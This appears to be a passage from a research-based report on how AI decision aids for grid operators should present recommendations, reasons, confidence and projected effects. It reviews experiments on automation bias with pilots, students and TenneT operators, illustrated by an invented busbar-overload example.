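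### Advice and evidence in a vehicle-selection task

Results from a task somewhat closer to control-room work suggest the opposite. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students at the University of Western Australia each completed 120 missions, half of them with recommendations. In each mission, they had 60 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones. They compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, applied weightings that changed between missions, and adjusted for conditions along the route, such as traffic.

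One group had only these raw figures. A medium-information group also saw bars with the system's calculated score for each vehicle on each criterion. A high-information group saw bars that also showed how each route condition contributed to the score. The two fuller displays correspond roughly to SAT levels 2 and 3.

The system sometimes missed a route condition or miscalculated its effect. On 17.5% of missions, the error made it recommend the wrong vehicle. On other missions, the errors were too small to change the recommendation, so that students could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake. After each choice, students in the medium- and high-information groups had three seconds to mark the displayed information as accurate or inaccurate.

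| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 85% | 89% |
| Information correctly marked accurate or inaccurate | 94% | 93% |
| Time per correct choice | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 58.5 | 61.5 |

Accepting every recommendation would have led to the right choice 82.5% of the time. With advice, the students did better than the system alone and better than they did without advice. Their ability to recognise faulty information fell by a small but statistically detectable one percentage point, equivalent to less than one of the 60 missions in each half. The measure also counts correct recognition of accurate information, so it does not show whether students missed more faults.

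Recommendations made no detectable difference to trust or workload, but the amount of information did. The high-information group rated its trust at 2.57 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for the medium group. It took 15.7 seconds to make a correct choice, compared with 19.9 for the medium group and 14.2 for students who saw only raw figures. It also rated its workload lower than the medium group did, at 52.9 out of 100 compared with 59.3, probably because simple symbols showed what had gone into each score.

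Gegoff and colleagues predicted that extra information would help most when there was no recommendation, because students would have more reason to study it. They do seem to have studied it harder. They judged its accuracy slightly better, and without recommendations they reported a higher workload when they had extra information than when they had none. But extra information raised the accuracy of their choices only alongside a recommendation, to 91%. Without one, students with extra information chose correctly 86% of the time, which was not a reliable improvement on raw figures. This contrast comes from comparisons the researchers had planned in advance, but their overall test did not show that the benefit of extra information depended on having a recommendation.

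A plausible explanation for the missing advantage is that examining evidence and combining it are separate tasks. A student who had checked every bar still had to weigh three scores against one another, a step the recommendation already included. Bad advice was also easy to recover from because there were only two vehicles. A student who found a serious error in the recommendation knew to pick the other vehicle, whereas an operator who rejects the split at Ashby still needs a remedy. Students also judged 94% of the information correctly, which left little room for closer study to help. The researchers add that students received feedback after every mission, which may have affected the results.

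### Airline pilots choosing where to land

Professionals have to make choices with many more possible answers. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator and had them decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. All of them had a table of nearby airports with the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. The researchers divided them into four groups of eight:

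- The recommendation group saw the table ranked by the AI during an emergency, with up to three airports marked as recommended.
- The continuous-support group saw possible problems highlighted in yellow or red throughout the flight, with no recommendation.
- The combined group had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline group had only the table.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand.

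One scenario closely resembles the Denholm fault. A power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the system, which had no data on traffic, recommended Hanover. Hanover looked sensible, but other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations were over-reliant, as were four with continuous support, three with both and one with the plain table.

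Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant. With eight pilots per group, chance could easily explain the gap between six and four, so the study does not show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The pilots' reasoning is more informative. In the recommendation group, only two pilots thought of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options.

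Continuous support was not neutral either, because a warning colour on one option can work as a recommendation for another. The system highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wetness in a few words, but many with AI support found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

The ranked list also influenced which airports pilots considered first. After an engine failure in another scenario, all eight pilots in the recommendation group started from the airports the system had marked, while those with continuous support more often came up with their own options. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with AI support tended to consider only the first airport in the table, while those with the plain table were more likely to look at the first few. Continuous support helped most in the heart attack scenario, because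 pilots had used the quiet part of the flight to prepare a plan. It helped less after the engine failure, which kept them busy for several minutes while the aircraft flew on.

In interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights. But 30 most valued having the information in one place, which even the plain table provided.

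### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT's GridOptions tool offers operators a set of strategies for preventing overloads on the Dutch grid. Its developers class it as evaluative AI, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as leaving full control with the human. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how the first version worked. It covered nine substations in a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid, and operators used it in the evening to plan the next day. A strategy sets the switch positions for every period of that day. The software produces the set in five stages:

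1. A fast approximation calculates the power flows for each permitted arrangement of switches in each period, both with all equipment working and with any one item out of service. At most three busbars may be split at once.
2. The software keeps arrangements that stay within limits for a long time. It takes the longest-lasting one first, then looks for the longest-lasting one that covers whichever period has the fewest choices so far, and repeats. The developers call this "Tetris selection".
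3. It links the arrangements into strategies for the whole day. Each step has a cost that reflects line loads and the amount of switching, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest sequence. The software repeats this with many different weightings, so some strategies favour low loads and others favour little switching.
4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use and takes a few from each group, including the best on each criterion and the best on average. This normally leaves 20 to 30 strategies that differ in kind, where a simple ranking might return many versions of the same action.
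5. The simulator that operators already use recalculates the flows for these strategies more precisely.

According to Viebahn and colleagues, relatively simple strategies often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. But producing a new set of strategies every day took too much computing time, and operators would have had to understand each one before using it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which was less varied but already familiar to the operators. The software recalculated the effects of those strategies each day, and the developers planned to revise the list only occasionally, perhaps monthly, after going through new strategies with the operators.

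Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded how operators use the tool and divided the process into 20 steps. In the first four, the operator decides to analyse the next day, opens the tool and chooses the data. In the next six, the operator examines the problem, first looking at an overview of the default strategy, in which no busbar is split, to find the overloaded hours, then opening a detailed table to see which lines are affected and how badly. The operator doesn't add the proposed strategies to the overview until step 12. The operator then picks the most promising one, checks it in the same table and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move.

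In this order, the operator understands the problem before seeing any solution, which should make it easier to notice a strategy that doesn't fit. However, an outdated limit would distort both the problem and the solution.

In the evaluation, each of the tool's eight users, all senior operators at TenneT, completed a guided exercise of 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Their score on a trust and acceptance questionnaire was 69.2 out of 100, which the paper calls moderate trust.

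Only three operators rated usability and workload. The researchers chose two for doing very well in the exercise and the third for doing less well. The three operators gave usability 91.7 out of 100 and workload 0.0, the lowest possible score. These ratings show that people who know the tool find it easy to use for a few tasks on an uneventful day, but they are little evidence of how operators would find it on a difficult shift.

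The test included no poor AI advice. Viebahn and colleagues, some of whom work for TenneT, acknowledge this and suggest testing whether operators can detect and handle a less suitable proposal. Until someone runs that test, the claim that showing several options reduces over-reliance in this control room rests on Miller's argument and on experiments elsewhere.

### What options cost in time

Options and evidence take time to read, which operators may not have. In Kornowicz's experiment, people took 41 seconds per estimate both without help and with only the AI's answer. They took 52 seconds when they could open the evidence, 56 when it was already on the screen, and 57 when they saw both the evidence and the answer. So the delay came from reading the evidence, and adding an answer did not shorten it. That would also explain why Le and colleagues found no difference in time between their groups,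 all of whom had evidence to read. In Gegoff and colleagues' task, a recommendation saved 1.3 seconds per correct choice. Compared with raw figures, the medium-information display added 5.7 seconds on average and the high-information display only 1.5, so the delay depends a good deal on how the display presents the evidence.

The airline pilots did not decide reliably faster with recommendations than with continuous support in any scenario. After the engine failure, all three groups with AI support decided about 85 to 120 seconds sooner than the group with the plain table, though the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone. In the medical emergency, pilots who saw both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those who saw only recommendations, a difference just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to preparation, because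 pilots who already had an airport in mind could treat the recommendation as confirmation, while the others had to check it from scratch.

These results probably understate the disadvantages of an evidence-only display at Ashby, because none of the participants had to come up with an action themselves. The students chose between two vehicles, Kornowicz's participants judged one yes-or-no question at a time, the house-price task had three possible answers, and even the pilots had a table of airports to choose from. Coming up with an action is the slow part of a grid operator's work, and the display takes over that part when it shows a set of options.

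A short list may therefore be a better compromise than no recommendation at all. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. At each step, players had to choose from a smaller set of actions selected by an AI, and an algorithm adjusted how much choice they had. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than those without it and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone. But an operator who knows about the damaged joint on the Denholm line may need an action that the AI has excluded, and a control room that allowed it would loosen the restriction that produced the players' gains.

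## Showing the AI's reasons and confidence

Any of these displays can also show the AI's reasons or confidence. At Ashby, the recommendation to split the busbar might come with a sentence such as "The Denholm line has room to spare", a calculation of the load on each line, or a figure such as "90% confident". This information can expose the faulty step in wrong advice, at least to an operator who has overheard the phone call about the Denholm line. But it can also make advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong.

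### How to tell the two effects apart

If the AI's reasons help operators spot faults, operators reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Sensitivity (d′) rises, and response bias (c) stays the same or moves towards rejection. If the reasons only make the advice more convincing, operators accept more of it, whether right or wrong, so the correct rejection rate falls and c becomes more negative while d′ stays the same.

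Operators might also use reasons mainly to confirm that advice is right. They would then accept more right advice and the same amount of wrong advice. By the formulas for the two measures, d′ would rise and c would become more negative by half as much, although operators would be no more willing to accept an error. A more negative c is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless the correct rejection rate also falls.

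| If reasons mainly... | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expose faults | Same or more | More | Higher | Unchanged or towards rejection |
| persuade | More | Less | Unchanged | Towards acceptance |
| confirm good advice | More | Same | Higher | Towards acceptance |

### Airline pilots who checked less

In an early experiment with professionals, more explanation was associated with more trust and less checking. In a 2016 study for NASA, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as ground operators who had to find new landing sites for aircraft quickly. Each pilot diverted 36 aircraft with the help of an automated flight planner. The basic display showed a recommended airport and runway. A second display added the probability of landing at the first attempt, and a third also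 gave reasons, such as conditions on the approach. With all three displays, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the planner's advice.

Pilots trusted the basic display least and the one that gave the AI's reasons most. They opened the source data for 62–65% of recommendations with the basic display, but for only 28–44% with the two fuller ones. When the recommended landing had at least an 80% chance of success, pilots looked at other airports in 74% of cases with the basic display and 37–38% with the fuller ones. When the best available chance was between 40% and 65%, they looked at other airports about three-quarters of the time with all three displays.

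Almost all of this change came with the probability figure, and the written reasons added little. They may not have explained much, either. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a better way for the planner to make decisions, but it already worked in essentially that way.

The paper's abstract also states that pilots agreed with the planner more often when they had more explanation, but the test reported in the paper found no significant effect. The reduced checking was not necessarily a mistake, because the planner always recommended the option its algorithm rated best, and pilots who spent less time on safe landings had more time for risky ones. The researchers planted no errors, so the experiment could not show whether the pilots would have missed one.

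### The evidence up to 2021

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experiments, including NASA's, found in a systematic search of work published from 2000 to the start of 2021. The overall trend favoured transparency. Situation awareness improved or stayed the same in the nine studies that measured it, and workload rose in only two studies. When people had to respond to proposals, several studies found better decisions, and in at least one, people accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice. The benefits were less clear when people only monitored an automated system.

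This evidence was encouraging but fairly thin for control rooms. About half of the 17 studies had military settings, and 12 used students or other non-experts. The one set of nuclear simulator experiments used licensed operators and gave mixed results.

In later experiments, showing people fuller reasons often improved their decisions, but mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. They became hardly any better at catching wrong advice, and were no better at it with the more reliable systems that a control room would want.

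### Showing the calculation

Much of this later evidence comes from the University of Western Australia, where researchers have repeatedly used the vehicle-selection task from Gegoff and colleagues' comparison of advice with evidence alone. In a 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with a lean display and half with a fuller one. The lean display showed how heavily the system weighted each criterion, such as fuel use. The fuller display also showed the system's calculation, using bars with a symbol and a number for each route condition included, such as rain.

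Operators could spot the system's errors by comparing this calculation with a map and a list of alerts on the same screen, which showed the true conditions. The bar had no rain symbol if the system had missed rain on a route, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the rain's effect.

| | Lean display | Calculation visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
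| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust (out of 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

The results fit confirmation best. Students seem to have used the calculation to reassure themselves about good advice, which would also explain why they decided faster. With the calculation, they accepted five more of every 100 right recommendations but rejected almost the same share of wrong ones. The shift in response bias (c), 0.14, is close to half the 0.34 rise in sensitivity (d′), as expected if only the acceptance of right recommendations changed.

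A mixture of exposure and persuasion could produce the same averages. If d′ had risen while c stayed the same, students would have caught about five more of every 100 errors. The shift towards acceptance would have cancelled about four of those five. Choosing between these explanations would require a record of what students looked at before they decided, which the experiment did not collect.

Showing the AI's reasons can also make its errors harder to catch. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a fuller display rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones (a lower d′).

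### When the AI is usually right

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether showing people the system's calculation still helps when the system makes errors less often. They randomly divided 193 students and members of the public into four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The system was reliable on 65% of missions for two groups and on 90% for the other two. At each level of reliability, one group saw only the system's final scores and the other also saw how it had calculated them.

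On every mission, participants chose a vehicle and judged whether the displayed information was accurate. The researchers counted right advice as correctly used only if people accepted it and judged the information correctly. By this measure, people correctly used right advice an average of 88% of the time when they saw only the final scores and 94% when they saw the calculation. Those who saw only the scores used right advice correctly less often with the 65% system than with the 90% system. Showing the calculation removed that difference and reduced the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. Trust depended on the system's reliability but not on the display.

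So seeing the calculation kept people from dismissing good advice just because the system was often wrong, but it didn't help them catch the errors of a system that was usually right. With the 90% system, people who could see the calculation rejected 65% of wrong recommendations, compared with 67% for those who saw only the final scores. With the 65% system, people who could see the calculation rejected 76%.

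The gap between 76% and 65% is tentative. It comes from a planned comparison, but the overall test found no reliable effect on correct rejections, and each user of the 90% system saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. The lack of improvement among users of the 90% system who saw the calculation is more worrying for a control room. Although they were reminded on every mission to check the information, as few operators would be, they still accepted about a third of the errors.

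People can use a calculation to spot an error only if they read it, and they tend to check a reliable source less. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether participants had skipped the calculation or looked at it without understanding it.

### Why a confidence figure may not help

A designer might try to solve this by marking the recommendations that need a closer look. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of the students a label with each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

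Students with the labels did no better overall than students without them. Their d′ was 1.98 and they rejected 72% of wrong recommendations, compared with 1.99 and 73% for students without labels. Their responses to each label show that they had not ignored the labels.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
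| d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The confidence labels changed how readily students accepted advice (c) but barely changed how well they distinguished correct from incorrect advice (d′). Students became more wary of all "somewhat confident" advice and more willing to accept all "highly confident" advice. The researchers had expected the "somewhat confident" label to prompt students to check the displayed calculation when they needed to, but the label did not make the calculation any more useful.

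The likely reason is that a label gives students nothing to check. A student can compare a bar chart with the map and see that the rain is missing, which distinguishes this recommendation from a sound one. The label "somewhat confident" applied equally to 30 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, so it could not help students tell them apart. Students could use it to decide how carefully to check, but they still needed other evidence to find the mistake.

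Operators who use a confidence figure to make as many correct choices as possible may miss more of the AI's errors. Students made the right choice on about 88% of "highly confident" recommendations, slightly less often than if they had accepted them all. Given how well they could tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, the best cut-off for accepting a recommendation would have raised this to about 92%. But they would then have caught only about 37% of the errors with that label, instead of the 64% they did catch.

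The most dangerous errors in a control room may be those the AI presents with high confidence. The outdated Denholm limit would probably produce such an error, because the AI would calculate its confidence from the same faulty database.

Confidence figures have helped under other conditions. Tatasciore and colleagues discuss a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. However, low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, and many pilots rejected all of it. This worked well on average but meant rejecting some correct advice. Graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, have also helped people who had a second task to do. Someone too busy to check everything may gain more from a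 hint about where to look than a student with a single task would.

In a second laboratory, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) asked people to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of imperfect advice. Showing confidence estimates beside the recommendations did not improve how people used the advice.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told 72 students beforehand what the aid took into account: the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and the rules for avoiding collisions. The students followed the advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study. But the researchers had also changed the aid, which had previously ignored the collision rules, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

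### Letting operators choose how much to see

People might read reasons more carefully if they ask for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which reports two experiments using the vehicle task and a system that was right 80% of the time. In the first, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose either the lean display or the visible calculation. In the second, 88 students started with the lean display and could click to open the calculation. All the students also completed missions without a choice of display.

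Participants opened the calculation on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 students never opened it and 12 opened it every time. Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than when they had either display all the time.

In the first experiment, students chose the calculation for missions they found harder. They rated the difficulty of those missions at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the rest. They did not choose it reliably more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. It is sensible to get help with harder decisions, but difficulty is a poor guide to when the AI has made a mistake. The overload at Ashby looks routine, so an operator would have no particular reason to open the calculation on the one afternoon when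 the limit was out of date.

The effect in the first experiment was also closer to pure persuasion than in the 2024 study. When students had no choice of display, the calculation raised their acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92% and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, with no detectable change in d′. They also rejected slightly fewer wrong recommendations, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the preview, or switching displays between missions, had weakened the usual benefit, so they removed both from the second experiment. In that experiment, students had a higher d′ with the calculation than with the lean display in the last block of missions but not in the first, which suggests that they needed practice to use it well.

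Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments with this task. On average, the visible calculation raised d′ and the acceptance of right advice, and moved c towards acceptance. It also saved time, reduced workload and increased trust, but it did not change the correct rejection rate. All six experiments came from one laboratory and used one kind of task, so the pooled result is not independent confirmation.

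### A dashboard and a chat assistant

An AI adviser built on a language model can give its reasons by answering the operator's questions. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a more conventional dashboard. Its 57 participants, all with some experience of AI or machine learning, reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI's verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six. The researchers chose the alerts so that the AI's reported confidence did not help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

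One group of 19 saw only the verdict. A second group had a dashboard that showed which measurements contributed to the verdict and what would have changed it. The dashboard also let people try other values. The third group could ask questions of a chat assistant, which used the same analyses and replied in prose. Everyone decided once before using the interface and again afterwards.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
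|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of explanation went with higher accuracy, but anyone who agreed with every AI verdict would have scored 0.70, almost as much as the chat group. Relative self-reliance fell. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, those in the chat group kept their correct judgement only 11% of the time. Yet they rated the assistant's explanations slightly higher than the dashboard group rated theirs (4.10 compared with 3.90), and the two groups reported almost the same trust (4.23 and 4.20).

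The first two rows of the table also give a rough estimate of how each group treated right and wrong verdicts. If H is the share of right verdicts that people accepted and F the share of wrong ones, and if each decision was simply to agree or disagree, then:

agreement = 0.7H + 0.3F

accuracy = 0.7H + 0.3(1 − F)

Solving these equations suggests that the verdict-only group accepted about 76% of right verdicts and 70% of wrong ones, compared with 93% and 70% for the dashboard group and 93% and 80% for the chat group. Like the visible calculation in the vehicle task, the dashboard would then have led people to accept more right advice without catching more errors. Their self-reliance could still fall, because it covers only the errors they had spotted at the start. The chat assistant would have increased acceptance of right verdicts by the same amount, but people would have caught even fewer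 of the wrong ones, as we would expect if it persuaded them.

The statistics support only part of this account. Nguyen and colleagues found significant differences on every measure in the table, but they tested all three groups together and never compared the dashboard directly with the chat assistant. The test statistics for agreement and the two reliance measures are also several times larger than would normally be expected from 57 people whose results varied this much, possibly because the analysis treated repeated decisions by the same person as if they came from different people. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether it did. If each person were counted once, the drop in self-reliance from 0.57 to 0.11 would still be hard to attribute to chance. The difference between 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the chat assistant could easily be due to chance, and so could the small difference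 in accuracy.

The researchers suggest that fluent prose made the AI's uncertainty less noticeable, while the raw measurements on the dashboard encouraged people to look for themselves. They did not record what people looked at, so this is a guess, but it could plausibly happen at Ashby. If an operator asked whether the Denholm line had room, a chat assistant would reply that it had 310 megawatts to spare, without showing where that number came from. A dashboard that listed the line's limit as 1,000 megawatts, with the date of the last update, would at least let an operator who knew about the damaged joint see which figure was wrong.

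## Showing the projected effects of an action

A display can give the AI's reasons for recommending that the operator split the busbar at Ashby. It can also show a projection, which is an estimate of what will happen to the grid if the operator agrees, such as "Corley 94%, Denholm 83%". Operators may find a projection easier to judge than reasons because it uses the same units and limits as their other screens. But a projection depends on a forecast, data and a model of the grid, and operators can't tell from a percentage how good any of these are.

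### From measurements to a predicted load

To predict the load on a line at 14:40, software goes through five steps:

1. It collects the current state of the grid: the flow on each line, the position of each switch and the output of each power station.
2. It replaces today's 14:00 figures for wind, other generation and demand with the forecast for 14:40.
3. It applies the proposed action to its model of the grid, here by opening the switch between the two sections of busbar.
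4. It runs a load-flow calculation, which finds the flow on every line. The power entering each substation has to match the power leaving it, and the power has to divide among the available paths according to their electrical properties.
5. It divides each predicted flow by the line's limit to get a percentage.

A mistake at any step affects the result. If the wind forecast is too low, the predicted load will be too low even if the calculation is correct. An outdated limit introduces an error only at step 5, where the software divides a correct flow by the wrong number.

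### What a single figure hides

On another afternoon in the invented example, both lines have their full limit of 1,000 megawatts. Without action, the Corley line would reach 105% of its limit and the Denholm line 82%. Splitting the busbar would lower Corley to 91% but raise Denholm to 96%.

The busbar split also changes which line's load rises more when wind power increases. With the split, each extra 100 megawatts of wind power adds 3 percentage points to the load on the Denholm line and 1 point to the load on the Corley line. Without it, the two figures are reversed. If the wind farms produce 200 megawatts more than forecast, the split overloads the Denholm line.

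| | Wind as forecast | 200 megawatts more wind |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Corley 105%, Denholm 82% | Corley 111%, Denholm 84% |
| Split the busbar | Corley 91%, Denholm 96% | Corley 93%, Denholm 102% |

A display that shows only "highest load after the split: 96%" is correct for the forecast but omits the rest of this table. The operator cannot see how little extra wind would overload the Denholm line, or that the split would still leave the grid better off than doing nothing.

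A range would show part of this. Suppose errors in the wind forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 megawatts. The load on the Denholm line would then fall between 87% and 105% on 95% of such afternoons, and the chance of an overload would be about 19%. The range shows how bad the overload could be, and the probability shows how likely it is.

The display could instead show how large a forecast error would cause a problem, for example "Denholm overloads if wind exceeds the forecast by 133 megawatts." An operator can compare that figure with the latest readings from the wind farms, which they can't do with a probability of 19%.

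A comparison with doing nothing also helps keep operators from rejecting a worthwhile action because of its risks. An operator who learned only that the Denholm line might reach 102% after the split could reject it and leave Corley heading for 111%. But almost any remedy looks good next to an overload, so the operator also needs to compare the split with other remedies. Suppose that shifting generation from north to south would leave the highest load at 97%, rising by only half a point for each extra 100 megawatts of wind. A list ordered by projected load would put the split first, at 96%, but with 200 megawatts more wind, the split would be at 102% and the generation shift at 98%.

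Finally, the display could let the operator run a what-if simulation, which repeats the simulation with different assumptions. An operator at Ashby might add a 100-megawatt cut in wind output to the split. The load on the Denholm line would then be 93% with the wind as forecast, and 99% if 200 megawatts more wind power were available than forecast. Rerunning the simulation takes time and helps only if the operator changes an input. The same inputs would return 96% again, which could feel like confirmation.

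### An early assistant with a built-in test

A prototype from 2023 made the operator's own test a fixed step in the procedure. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues at enliteAI, a company in Vienna, adapted an AI that could already run a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines by itself (*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, 2023). They had trained the AI by trial and error in a simulator, and it won a 2022 competition that RTE had initiated.

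In the adapted version, the AI proposes and the operator decides:

1. Software monitors the grid and calls on the AI only when it expects trouble, such as a line exceeding its limit.
2. The AI searches for switching actions, or sequences of them, that would relieve the problem.
3. The display ranks the best candidates. Besides the relief that each would bring, the software considers whether the grid could then withstand the loss of another component.
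4. The operator tests candidates in a load-flow simulation.
5. The operator confirms one of them, the software applies it, and monitoring continues from the new state.

The AI produces its recommendations in less than three seconds. According to Fuxjäger and colleagues, operators have between a few minutes and several hours to deal with an overload, so most of that time is left for the test. The researchers evaluated the AI's decisions in simulation but did not evaluate how operators used the prototype, so we don't know whether operators would run the test before confirming, or notice a worrying result.

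The same AI can also plan the next day, and a setting controls how strongly it favours switching over changes in generation, which cost more. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested several settings on simulated days with overloads. Using only changes in generation left 0.68% of the overload that would have occurred without action, and using only switching left 5.2%. A middle setting left 0.39%, with about a fifth of the generation changes and 57% of the switching. An operator could compare the projected results of several such plans before choosing one.

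### Testing an action against a different forecast

Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested their AI's switching plans against errors in the wind forecast. The AI planned for the original forecast, and the researchers then ran those plans in four other scenarios without letting the AI adjust them. One scenario had 10% more wind power everywhere and another had 10% less. The other two had 25% more in the east and 25% less in the west, or the reverse. Wind supplied about a quarter of the power on this grid, so these were substantial changes.

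For each overload, the researchers compared the highest line load under the plan with the highest load if nobody had acted. Over 75% of the switching actions still reduced the overload when the wind differed from the forecast. A small share made it much worse, and the researchers called some of these results potentially disastrous. A few actions had also backfired under the original forecast, but many more did so in the altered futures, often by a larger margin.

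Under this measure, an action succeeds if it reduces an overload, even if it doesn't remove it. The split at Ashby would therefore count as a success with 200 megawatts of extra wind, because the highest load would be 102% instead of 111%. The test also allowed only switching, whereas operators could change generation as well if a plan began to fail. However, Fuxjäger and colleagues describe the four futures as arbitrary, and none included a fault in the grid data.

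The few harmful actions matter most for the display. An operator who knew that three-quarters of all switching actions still work when the forecast is poor would not know whether the one on the screen was among them. The software could test each candidate action against several versions of the forecast and show the worst result beside the expected one. Fuxjäger and colleagues recommend such a check and were considering adding one to their assistant.

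### What newer grid tools have added

Newer designs include warnings about the AI itself. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents a set of open-source tools from the AI4REALNET project, in which enliteAI also takes part. Its operator interface, InteractiveAI, shows a live view of the grid, risk notifications, an event history, and suggestions that operators can adopt. Separate functions estimate uncertainty and try to predict when the AI will fail. The project planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026 and to publish further releases until March 2027. Bessa reports no results from operators.

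According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, Marot and colleagues had already proposed that an assistant should raise an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. At Ashby, such an alarm might give the operator an extra half hour to look for a remedy by hand. GridOptions, by contrast, gives operators projections from the simulator they already use.

AINETUS also includes a neural network that estimates the power on each line from the power entering and leaving the grid at each substation. Its developers trained it to respect the rule that power entering a substation must match power leaving it. Bessa notes that traditional tools are robust but can be too slow to search through switching actions in real time. A faster calculation would let a display test many more versions of the forecast, though it would not correct a wrong figure for the wind.

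### Errors that the advice and the projection share

A projection can expose a bad recommendation only if it doesn't share the recommendation's error. Suppose 100 of the AI's recommendations are wrong. In 60 cases, the AI's search missed something that a full simulation would show, such as an overload on a distant line. The other 40 stem from bad input data that the simulator also uses, such as the outdated Denholm limit, so their projections show no problem.

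An operator who read every projection perfectly would therefore catch at most 60 of the 100 errors. An operator who noticed 70% of those 60 would catch 42, and a clearer display that raised the rate to 90% would increase that to 54. Operators would need information from outside the simulator to catch any of the other 40.

The projection would still be useful. If those 100 errors occurred among 10,000 recommendations, and the operator rejected every recommendation with a bad projected outcome, 40 errors would remain among 9,940 recommendations. A good projected outcome would therefore reduce the chance that the advice was wrong from 1% to about 0.4%. But operators may treat it as proof that the advice is right and stop asking colleagues whether anything has changed.

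Repeating the test does not help either, because the same simulator run on the same data would miss the same errors each time. If it missed 40% of errors in one run, it would still miss that 40% after three. Three independent checks that each missed 40% would together miss only about 6%, because an error would have to get past all of them.

In procedures like Fuxjäger and colleagues', the AI and the operator both test actions by simulation. If both simulations use the same forecast and grid model, the operator's test adds little protection against errors in that forecast or model.

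### Independent checks and their cost

The remedy is a check that does not depend on the faulty information. Which check would work depends on where the fault lies.

| Source of the error | Example at Ashby | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The reduced Denholm limit is missing | Maintenance records or a call to the crew |
| Forecast | Wind output is 200 megawatts higher than expected | A forecast from another supplier, or recent readings |
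| Model of the grid | The software has an open switch recorded as closed | A comparison of calculated and measured flows |
| Calculation | A quick approximation leaves out an effect | A more detailed simulator |

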